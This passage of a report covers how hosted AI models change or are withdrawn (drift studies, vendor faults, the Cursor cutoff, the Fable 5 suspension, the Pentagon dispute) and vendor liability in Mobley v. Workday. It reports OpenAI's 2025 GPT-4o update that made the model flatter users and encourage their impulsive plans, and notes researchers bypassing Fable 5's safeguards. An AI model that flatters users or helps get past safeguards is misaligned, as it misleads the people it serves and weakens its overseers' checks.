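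Systems that make decisions about people can have the same gap. Suppose that the county in the benefits example negotiates the right to approve every new version of the integrator's software. The integrator also maintains a list of words that the software uses to find monthly pay on a payslip. If the integrator adds "total" to the list, the software may start to read annual totals as monthly incomes, with no change to its version number. The county would also need the right to approve, delay or reverse changes to that list. It would need to find out about changes that never reach its own computers too, such as a vendor's unannounced update to a hosted AI model.

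## Checking who can change or withdraw a hosted AI model

A product that calls a hosted model can start to behave differently even though its owner has changed nothing, because the vendor or a cloud host can alter the model or stop supplying it. As with the CrowdStrike update, the customer's version settings may not cover the change.

A reviewer can ask the integrator for the exact model name that its software sends with each call. The reviewer then asks who could change the responses and who could cut off access to the model.

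### Why an unchanged product can behave differently

Vendors often offer a model under two kinds of name. A moving name points to whichever version the vendor currently prefers, and a snapshot name refers to one fixed version. An integrator that uses a moving name gets each new version as soon as the vendor redirects the name. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same moving name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

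A vendor can also change the safety filters around a model. In June 2026 Anthropic added a filter to its model Claude Fable 5 to block one way of bypassing the model's safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the new filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic notifies the user. An integrator's software could therefore request one model and receive an answer from another.

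Sometimes the model and filters stay the same but the machines or software that run them develop a fault. Finally, a vendor can retire a snapshot, which forces everyone who relied on it to move to another version by a date that the vendor chooses. In 2023 OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months, according to the essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*

| What changes | Who can change it | Does a snapshot name prevent it? |
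|---|---|---|
| The version behind a moving name | Model vendor | Yes, until the vendor retires the snapshot |
| Safety filters | Whoever runs the filters | No |
| Servers and the software that runs the model | Model vendor or cloud host | No |
| Whether the model is available at all | Model vendor, cloud host or a government | No |

### The 2023 study of drift

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known measurement of such changes, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. It is now mainly of historical interest because vendors have long since replaced the models.

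In one task, the first version of the study asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all of them were. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that a test made up only of primes could not show that GPT-4 had lost ability. It reported a test on 500 numbers that were not prime, in which the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime". Neither version was really checking for divisors. The model's usual answer had changed, which looked like a collapse in ability when every number tested was prime.

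Chen and his co-authors then added 500 non-prime numbers. In the revised study, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. A model that always answered "not prime" would score 50%, close to GPT-4's June score. GPT-4's March score looks much better than guessing, but many of the added numbers were probably easy to rule out because they were even or ended in 5. The critics had left out numbers with small factors. So the March version could probably spot easy non-primes, which is much less than being able to test for primes.

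The prompt instructed the models to reason step by step, but in June GPT-4 mostly gave a one-word answer instead. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the fall came from GPT-4 no longer following the prompt.

The code-writing test shows why a deployer should care about a model's output format as well as its ability. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy programming problems and ran the answers unedited. The share of GPT-4's answers that worked fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Once the researchers removed everything that was not code, 70% of the June answers worked, so GPT-4 had become better at the problems even though a product that ran its answers directly would have broken.

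The county's benefits system could fail in the same way. Suppose the integrator's software expects the language model to return a monthly income as "2150", and after an update the model returns "$2,150 per month". The model has read the payslip correctly, but the software cannot interpret the reply and records no income. The county then holds the application because the recorded income does not match the data broker's records.

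Average scores can also hide changes that matter to individuals. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. A hiring tool could similarly keep the same pass rate after an update while passing different people.

Some answers will differ even when the model has not changed, because these models choose their words partly at random. When the researchers asked the March version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice, 2.8% of its answers changed, as did 7.0% of the June version's. But 27% of answers differed between the two versions, so randomness cannot explain most of the difference.

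### Faults on the vendor's side

Vendors may not notice that a change has made a model worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

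Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the new version because the automated tests looked good and a small trial group liked it. Its release checks did not test for flattery, and it did not announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

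OpenAI's account of the ChatGPT update shows that only OpenAI could reverse it. The company did so within days, helped by feedback from an enormous number of users. A fault that affected only benefit applications would produce far fewer complaints, and they would go to the county. Because the account concerns ChatGPT, it does not show that any customer's product failed.

Anthropic had a longer problem in the same year, without updating the models at all. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run its Claude models:

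- From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first. After a routine change to how the company spread its traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers made models occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
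- Also in late August, new code for choosing the next word exposed a hidden fault in another piece of software, which sometimes dropped the most likely word from consideration.

Users began reporting problems in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints, and it did not start investigating until late in the month. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, which is a drawback of limiting vendors' logs. Anthropic had fixed most of the faults by mid-September.

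Customers could not have avoided these faults by choosing a snapshot, but their exposure depended heavily on where they bought the model. At its peak, the routing fault affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and under 0.0004% on Google's cloud. The other two faults did not affect either platform. An integrator that compared answers from two platforms might have located the problem before Anthropic did, although with 0.8% of requests affected, it would have needed many comparisons.

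### OpenAI and Cursor

A vendor can also stop supplying a model on purpose. Cursor, a program that helps developers write code, offers models from several vendors. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end Cursor's access on 12 November.

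OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI said Musk's companies had broken its terms before, so it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to them. It gave the longest notice the contract provided, 76 days, and said it would not supply future models to Cursor.

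IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) interpreted the withdrawal partly as a competitive move because OpenAI also sells a rival coding tool, Codex. Cursor's users could still connect their own OpenAI accounts, so they did not depend entirely on the contract.

The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended access on 12 November and on 2 December announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the product, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement adds protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. The companies have not published the details, and according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. For three months, Cursor's customers had to plan for a loss of service that depended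 on negotiations they had no part in.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and, for selected security organisations, Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Three days later the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

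The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that several older models, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities. That claim rests on Anthropic's own testing, and the government has not published its full technical reasons, according to Appwrite's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access suspended* (2026).

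Companies that resold access could tell their customers very little. Vercel, which gives developers access to many vendors' models, wrote in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know "if or when" the model would return. Other Anthropic models kept working. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day, after a 19-day suspension. The cloud platforms were to follow. Mythos 5 came back first for a set of US organisations.

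The disruption was probably modest, because few products can have relied on a model that was three days old. The same order would have done much more damage if it had applied to a model that thousands of products had used for a year. A deployer would not find this risk by listing its suppliers, because the government that could stop the model is not one of them.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's usage terms

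In 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department disputed which uses of a model a vendor may forbid. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute, drawing on the court's opinion. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for US national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to include an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts. In late February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused.

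On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. It also told certain contractors to remove them from some systems and products, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Those contractors had to replace the model though they had no part in the dispute.

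Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, and the courts reached opposite results on them. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the designation under one law was unlawful. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her as finding no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

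The appeals judges did not dispute Lin's view of Anthropic's motives. They thought the second law required no bad motive, so it was enough that Claude might fail the department at a bad moment. As evidence, they relied on Claude having declined to answer some questions from researchers at a government agency, and on Anthropic having objected that an operation the department might carry out would break Anthropic's terms. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

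On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, but Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would grant the request. Meanwhile the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

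### A check on the deployer, or a private veto

Some people see a vendor's refusal as a useful check on the deployer, because vetoes such as refusing to help with mass surveillance are what make dispersed power a safeguard. Seventeen former national security officials took roughly this view in a court filing in October. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their argument that no company could keep a promise of safe development if any safeguard the Defense Department disliked could lead to a ban. Anthropic says in its petition that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

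Another reading is that the vendor is giving itself a veto over public bodies. Elected governments answer to voters and courts for their lawful actions, while a company's managers answer to neither for how they interpret their terms. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to prevent tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) also quotes the court's view that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

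I think a lot depends on when the refusal comes and whether the agency can use another vendor. If a vendor states its restrictions before an agency signs, the agency can buy from another firm, and the vendor has decided only what its own product will do. If a model refuses in the middle of an operation, or the vendor tightens its filters without notice, the agency may not have time to replace it. Restrictions stated before signing seem much easier to defend, and Anthropic's two prohibitions were in its contract terms. But the agency still had to trust that the model would do everything those terms allowed.

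The check also works only if other vendors refuse too, and vendors will not always be acting for the public's benefit when they refuse. OpenAI gave safety and trust as its reasons for leaving Cursor, but it also competes with Cursor, and outsiders cannot tell how much each of these influenced its decision. In the county's case, a vendor might ban its model from benefit decisions to protect claimants or to avoid bad publicity. Whatever the reason, the county would need another way to read payslips.

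### What a deployer can do, and what it costs

The easiest precaution is pinning, where the integrator calls a fixed snapshot of the model instead of a name that the vendor can point to a newer version. The deployer then misses improvements and corrections until it switches to a newer version, and it may face a larger change when the vendor retires the snapshot. Pinning also doesn't prevent filter changes, serving faults or withdrawal of the model.

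A regression test can catch some of the changes that pinning misses. The deployer runs a fixed set of cases with known answers through the live system on a schedule and compares the results. The set has to be large enough to distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose the county's language model normally misreads 2% of payslips, or about 10 in a set of 500, give or take 3. If an update raises the rate to 5%, the test will show about 25 errors, well outside the normal range. With only 50 payslips, the expected number would rise from 1 to 2 or 3, which could easily be chance.

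Even 500 cases would miss a small fault. When Anthropic was misrouting 0.8% of requests, about 4 of the 500 would have gone to the wrong servers, and some of those would still have been answered correctly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that none of the drift studies it reviews states how small a change it could have detected. A deployer should work out that limit for its own test. Most of the cost is staff time. At three minutes per payslip, preparing 500 correct answers would take 25 hours, and someone has to review the results each time the test is run.

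A second vendor protects against withdrawal only if the deployer has tested the replacement in advance. In the résumé example, suppose the backup model scores everyone five points lower. An applicant who would have scored 72 now gets 67 and falls below the threshold of 70. The employer therefore needs a separate threshold for the backup, as well as a second contract and another set of tests, and a second firm will handle applicants' data. Keeping an older model from the same vendor in reserve is cheaper and would have worked during the Fable 5 suspension, but it would not have helped if OpenAI had cut Cursor off.

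Running an open-weight model avoids unannounced changes and withdrawal, but the integrator has to pay for servers and for engineers who can find faults like those Anthropic had. The model may be less capable than the best hosted ones, though this matters less for reading payslips than for harder tasks. An open-weight model is probably the county's best long-term choice if the integrator is competent enough to maintain it.

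The county should also make sure that its caseworkers can still do the work by hand. If 40 applications arrive each day and reading the payslips for each one takes ten minutes, the work takes under seven hours, so one caseworker could cover a suspension as long as Fable 5's. A county with 4,000 applications a day would need about a hundred caseworkers, so it would have to arrange a backup system in advance.

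## Deciding whether a hiring software vendor is the employer's legal agent

A vendor that can change or withdraw a product is not automatically liable for the decisions its customers make with it. In US employment cases, the vendor's liability often depends on whether it was the employer's agent. A legal agent is a person or firm that acts on behalf of another, the principal, and subject to the principal's control. For example, a lawyer who negotiates for a client is the client's agent. This legal term is unrelated to AI agents.

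The main US laws against discrimination in hiring apply mostly to employers. But Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (which covers race and sex, among other characteristics), the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act all define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. A vendor that counts as an agent can therefore be liable for its own part in rejecting someone, even if nobody sues the employer.

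### The elements of agency

None of these laws defines "agent". In *Nationwide v. Darden* (1992), the Supreme Court held that such a term in a federal employment law normally keeps its common-law meaning, the one that judges developed over many cases. The usual summary of that meaning is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which the American Law Institute publishes. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, divides its definition into four elements:

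- The principal shows that it wants the agent to act for it.
- The agent acts on the principal's behalf.
- The agent is subject to the principal's control.
- The agent agrees to this, or simply does the work.

The haulage company that scores résumés with an integrator's software would easily meet three of these elements. It signed a contract, the scoring serves its hiring, and the integrator does the work. The remaining element, the third, is harder to meet because the company cannot inspect the scoring model or set how it weighs a forklift licence against ten years' experience.

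The Restatement's comments make the control element easier to meet. A person can be an agent even if the principal has no right to control the agent's professional judgement, and a right of control counts even if the principal never uses it. But the principal must be able to give further instructions after the relationship begins. A contract that calls the vendor an "independent contractor" does not settle whether the vendor is an agent.

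Courts apply a stricter test to decide whether an agent is also an employee, which would make the principal liable for the agent's wrongs. The principal must have the right to control the manner and means of the agent's work. Chang argues that applicants who sue a vendor don't need to prove this control, because the discrimination laws make the agent itself liable.

Control in this doctrine means the employer's control over the vendor, so a ruling that a vendor is an agent would not show that the vendor controls the hiring decisions.

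### How Mobley's claim survived

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 on, and that every employer rejected him. He is Black, over 40, and has anxiety and depression. One application was for a job that matched the contract work he was already doing at Hewlett Packard. He sued Workday but none of the employers.

In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Derek Mobley's complaint against Workday but let him rewrite it. She found it unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools is allegedly discriminatory" (quoted in Law and the Workplace, *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). A complaint about a system with several contributors has to identify whose conduct it challenges.

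Mobley's second complaint, which was more successful, gave three reasons why the discrimination laws covered Workday. Lin addressed them in July 2024 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because agencies find candidates and Mobley had found the jobs himself. She accepted that Workday could be an employer's agent, so she did not decide whether it was also an "indirect employer".

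Lin asked whether employers had handed over a function that they traditionally perform themselves. Rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are clearly such functions. It made no difference that software did the work, because earlier courts had looked at the function, not at how the agent carried it out. In a 1982 case, an outside administrator calculated pensions from tables that gave men higher payments, and the court held the administrator liable as the employer's agent. Lin pointed out that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

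Workday argued that an earlier appeals court decision, *Miller v. Maxwell's*, ruled out this kind of liability. In that case the court refused to hold individual supervisors liable, partly because they have limited resources and partly because employers already control their staff closely. Lin replied that neither reason fits a software company.

At the hearing, the judge had asked about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the law did not cover the vendor, it seemed that nobody would be liable. The vendor in this example has control, since it knows what the tool does and can change it.

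Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because Mobley had not shown any sign that Workday meant to discriminate. She allowed the disparate impact claims, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group whether or not anyone intended it.

As in Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike, this early ruling shows only that the claims are plausible. Mobley's run of rejections would be weak evidence by itself. If every employer interviewed a random 2% of applicants, a person who applied for 100 jobs would have about a 13% chance of getting no interviews. At 5%, the chance would be 0.6%. Lin also relied on the variety of employers, the allegations about biased training data, and rejections that arrived in the middle of the night.

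### Criteria that the employer chose

Lin gave two examples of software whose makers would not be agents: a spreadsheet an employer uses to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40, and an email program it uses to send rejections. In both cases, the employer alone decides whom to reject. According to the complaint, Workday's software did more than apply the employers' criteria "in a rote way", because it recommended some candidates and rejected others.

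To apply this distinction, a reviewer can ask who chose the rule that separated rejected applicants from accepted ones. If the haulage company rejects everyone without a forklift licence, the integrator's software only carries out the company's rule. If the software gives an applicant 62 points and the company's threshold is 70, the company chose the threshold, but the integrator and its model determined what a score of 62 means. The tenant-screening rulings in Connecticut and Massachusetts differed on similar grounds.

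A fast rejection suggests that the decision was automatic, but it doesn't show whether the employer or the vendor set the criterion. Mobley applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected by 1:50 a.m., which suggests that no person read his application. Chang treats such timing as a sign that the employer had delegated the decision. But an employer's own rule, such as one that screens out applicants without a required licence, can also trigger an instant rejection.

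The test becomes harder to apply further up the supply chain. Chang concludes that a firm that publishes an open-weight model is not the agent of an employer that runs it, because the employer has delegated nothing to the publisher. The case is less clear for a vendor whose hosted model scores résumés through an integrator's product. The vendor does part of the screening, but the employer may not know it exists and has probably never asked it to do anything. The *Mobley* orders do not cover this situation, since Workday dealt with the employers directly.

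### The nationwide age collective

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants about the age claim so that they could join it. The group, called a collective, covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform from 24 September 2020 onwards and were "denied employment recommendations".

In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided only that the applicants' claims were similar enough to proceed together for now. The claims share a "unified policy", the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. Whether that AI disadvantages people over 40 has the same answer for the whole group, even if some employers rely on it more than others. Workday can ask the court to break up the group once both sides have gathered evidence.

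Workday replied that nobody belonged in the group because it does not recommend anyone. The order describes a Workday tool, Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin saw no reason not to call this a kind of assessment. She wrote that the software could still take part in the decision even if it could not reject anyone without the employer's involvement.

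Workday also argued that there was no uniform policy, because each employer decides whether to use the AI features. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, Lin found that the group's definition already dealt with this, since it covers only applicants to employers that had used those features.

Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) quotes Workday as telling the court that "1.1 billion applications were rejected" using its software in the period, while Chang writes that the software processed about 1.1 billion. "Rejected" is probably right, since Law and the Workplace attributes the word to Workday. But neither account shows how many people Workday's AI turned away. One person can send hundreds of applications, and the total presumably includes younger applicants and rejections by recruiters who never looked at a rating.

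In July 2025 Lin extended the group to people whom employers had screened with HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024. HiredScore's Spotlight helps recruiters review candidates, and its Fetch suggests people for open jobs. Workday objected that it had bought HiredScore only after the complaint and that HiredScore ran on a separate platform with different algorithms. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin left these objections for the later stage when Workday can ask to break up the group, and told Workday to identify the customers that used HiredScore's AI features. She approved a plan for notifying applicants in December 2025.

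Workday can leave a customer out only by showing that the customer received no scores or rankings, or never used them to screen anyone. To show this, a vendor needs to know how its customers use its product, and many vendors do not know this.

### The federal agency's support and its withdrawal

In April 2024, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal discrimination laws, supported Mobley's theory. It told the court that Workday could be an agent because employers had apparently delegated at least some hiring decisions to it. *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers* explains that the EEOC considered a vendor with significant authority to act for an employer to be its agent. This may include a vendor that runs a selection procedure whose results the employer relies on.

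The EEOC removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website on 27 January 2025, a week after the change of administration. In April an executive order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In June 2024 the Supreme Court had ruled in *Loper Bright* that courts must interpret unclear laws themselves and need not defer to the agencies that enforce them.

These changes do not seem to have damaged the agency theory. Lin had relied on the words of the statutes and on earlier cases, and her July 2024 order did not mention the EEOC's brief. Chang argues that *Loper Bright* even helps plaintiffs, because it sends judges back to the ordinary legal meaning of "agent". That is one scholar's prediction, made in an essay that openly argues for vendor liability.

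On a related point, Workday used *Loper Bright* to argue that job applicants, unlike existing employees, cannot bring disparate-impact claims about age, and that the rulings to the contrary depended on deference to the EEOC. Lin rejected this on 6 March 2026, and Workday asked for permission to appeal three weeks later. Bussing notes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that courts may still agree with an agency even though they don't have to.

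The withdrawal probably affects access to evidence more than legal doctrine. A federal agency can investigate and demand records, while Mobley's lawyers have to request them through the court and have had mixed results.

### California's rule

In October 2025 California adopted regulations that define an agent as anyone who acts on an employer's behalf, directly or indirectly, "to exercise a function traditionally exercised by the employer". The definition expressly includes doing this through an automated decision system.

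The definition does not include the Restatement's third element, so an applicant suing under California law may not have to prove that the employer had any control over the vendor. The words "directly or indirectly" might also cover firms further up the supply chain, although no ruling in *Mobley* has addressed this.

The regulations, Lin's orders and the latest complaint in *Mobley* agree, but they are not very independent of one another. California finalised its definition after Lin's July 2024 order, and Mobley's lawyers wrote their complaint to fit both. Chang nevertheless counts the three as independent sources.

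In March 2026, Lin dismissed the California claims of applicants who live outside the state because the complaint did not connect their rejections to California. The plaintiffs then alleged that Workday designs, maintains and controls its tools from its California headquarters, and on 22 June 2026 she let the claims go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she also rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable only if its customers were. Under a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, an agent is directly liable for what it does on the employer's behalf.

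In 2024 Lin dismissed a claim that Workday aided discrimination by its customers, because Mobley had not said which employers had discriminated or how Workday knew. The plaintiffs can now pursue Workday under California law without first proving a case against each employer.

In the June order, Lin also struck out a theory that Workday is liable as an employer because it uses the same tools to hire its own staff. She did so because she had not given the plaintiffs permission to add the theory, and she did not decide whether it would have succeeded.

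### Workday's defence and the right of control

To support its defence that employers configure the software and make the decisions, Workday told the court that customers can "enable, disable, use, or ignore" its features. Comparing the powers of the two sides shows how far this is true:

| Component of control | Employer | Workday |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing what the system does | Holds its applicants' data and its own decisions | Tests its tools for bias, but cannot demand customers' applicant data |
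| Setting aims and thresholds | Writes the job posting and decides what to do with a rating | Designs how the software turns a posting and a résumé into a rating |
| Changing the system | Can reconfigure features | Builds and updates the tools |
| Stopping it | Can turn off a feature or end the contract | Could presumably withdraw a feature |
| Correcting a single decision | Can interview someone whom the software rated "low" | Cannot hire anyone for a customer |

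The evidence that employers are in charge is strong, but it may not help Workday much. Under the Restatement, a firm is an agent only if the principal has some control over it, so this evidence helps to prove that Workday was the employers' agent.

An employer that uses Workday gives up the moment-to-moment screening, but it can still cancel the contract, change the settings, audit the results and overrule individual ratings. Chang calls this arrangement "Functional Control Inversion" and argues that the retained right of control is enough to make the vendor the employer's agent, however rarely the employer uses it.

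Every software customer has rights like these. The employer with the spreadsheet can also stop using it and ignore what it shows, and Lin was clear that the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent. A retained right therefore cannot distinguish agents from toolmakers. To do that, Chang uses a second test, how much the software influences the decision, and the answer seems to depend mostly on this test.

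The comparison with professional judgement is also open to doubt. A client cannot tell her lawyer what the law means, but he must settle the case if she tells him to. An employer can rewrite its job posting but may not be able to instruct Workday to stop considering graduation dates. To find out, a reviewer can ask the employer to request that change for its own applicants. If the employer can only stop using the feature, its right of control is much weaker than the client's.

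When the plaintiffs stress that the software is a black box no employer can direct, they weaken the argument that Workday was subject to anyone's control. Lin noted that Workday's customers were not alleged to have tight control over its tools, and treated this as a reason to hold Workday liable separately. Her test of delegated functions avoids this conflict, and her order does not cite the Restatement. A higher court that required all four of the Restatement's elements of agency would have to resolve it.

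Workday's best argument is probably that employers never handed hiring decisions over to it. It argued this in November 2026 to oppose a class action. Chang expects a ruling on the evidence within the next few years. So far no court has found that Workday's tools discriminate, that Workday was in fact an agent, or that it is liable for anything.

Chang also expects vendors to argue that this kind of liability would cripple the software industry. Chang replies that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced it for decades and are still in business, and that makers of simple tools would be exempt. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a staffing agency can usually say why it rejected someone, while a software company may face claims from millions of people about ratings it cannot easily explain.

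### Recommendations that a recruiter can ignore

Many products only rate or rank applicants and leave a recruiter to decide whom to reject. Chang would treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost always follow the ratings, and as a toolmaker if they weigh a rating alongside other factors. A recruiter's final say would not excuse a biased rating that drove the result. The Supreme Court held in 1982 that a discriminatory step in a selection process is unlawful even if the overall result is balanced.

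Counting how often recruiters overrule the software can be a misleading way to apply this test. Suppose the software rates 600 of 1,000 applicants "low", and recruiters interview 6 of the 600. They may be following the ratings blindly, or the other 594 may really have been unsuitable. The employer could find out, without the vendor's help, by having recruiters review 100 randomly chosen "low" applicants without seeing their ratings. If recruiters would interview one of them, as the 1% rate predicts, the ratings are changing little. If they would interview ten, the ratings are deciding the outcome for many people.

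General chatbots raise the same question. Chang compares Workday with OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that a Georgia court decided for OpenAI in 2025. The journalist in that case realised within about 90 minutes that ChatGPT's answer to his question was false, so he still decided for himself what to believe. But a recruiter who pastes 300 résumés into a chatbot and interviews the ten it picks has delegated the screening. It is much less certain that this would make the chatbot's vendor an agent, because the vendor never agreed to screen applicants.

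Applicants can sometimes sue a vendor without claiming that it is the employer's agent. Lawyers including Jenny Yang, a former chair of the EEOC, took this approach in January 2026 when they filed *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* in a California state court. Eightfold's software recommends candidates for recruiters to review. The plaintiffs sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the law that gave Carmen Arroyo a right to her son's screening file, and a similar California law on investigative reports.

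Chang thinks the lawyers chose this route because Eightfold has less weight in the decision than Workday, though that is a guess. Reporting laws also have an advantage whatever the product, because an applicant who asks to see and dispute the information a company holds about her doesn't have to prove who rejected her, or that people like her were rejected more often. If the claim succeeds, applicants could gain some power to see and correct what the software holds about them, but employers and vendors would still decide how to score it.

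### Who holds the evidence of bias

If the case reaches trial, the plaintiffs will have to show that the software disadvantaged older, Black or disabled applicants. An order of 29 May 2026 by magistrate judge Laurel Beeler shows how hard it is to get that evidence. Maatman and colleagues summarise her decisions on four requests.

The plaintiffs asked for the results of Workday's own bias tests. Beeler refused because the results were protected by attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential. Workday had told her that its lawyers selected the data, that the tests were meant to support legal advice and not business decisions, and that it had not given the data to a regulator. Workday mentions its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet", but she held that it had not given up the privilege by revealing that the tests existed.

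The plaintiffs also asked for the applicant data of Workday's customers, which led to the dispute over "control" described earlier. Workday's standard contract lets it hand over a customer's data if a court orders it to, but Beeler held that this did not amount to control. Because some of the subpoenaed third parties were sending the plaintiffs back to Workday, she encouraged the two sides to work out a solution.

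She did order Workday to produce its EEO-1 reports, which give the government the race and sex of an employer's staff, and its documents for the federal office that monitors government contractors. Workday uses the same AI tools for its own hiring, so these documents could show whether it knew about disparities. They are a weak substitute for the tests, because they cover only one employer and the makeup of a workforce depends on much more than screening software. The last request, for applicants' names, lapsed because the plaintiffs had said elsewhere that they did not need the names.

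Neither side has all the evidence. Workday has test results that it need not show the plaintiffs, and its customers, more than 10,000 according to the complaint, each have records of their own applicants. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that the results stay privileged. This is sensible for a defendant, but it also gives vendors a reason to withhold the results from customers, since sharing them could weaken the privilege. An employer that wants to see a vendor's bias tests should ask for tests the vendor ran for business purposes.

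Even with all the records, it might be difficult to tell which firm's component caused a disparity. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) review research on AI hiring systems and three sets of rules that apply to them, including New York City's audit law, and argue that bias can come from how components interact. A program that extracts facts from résumés may work equally well for everyone, yet contribute to discrimination once an employer connects it to a particular ranking model and threshold.

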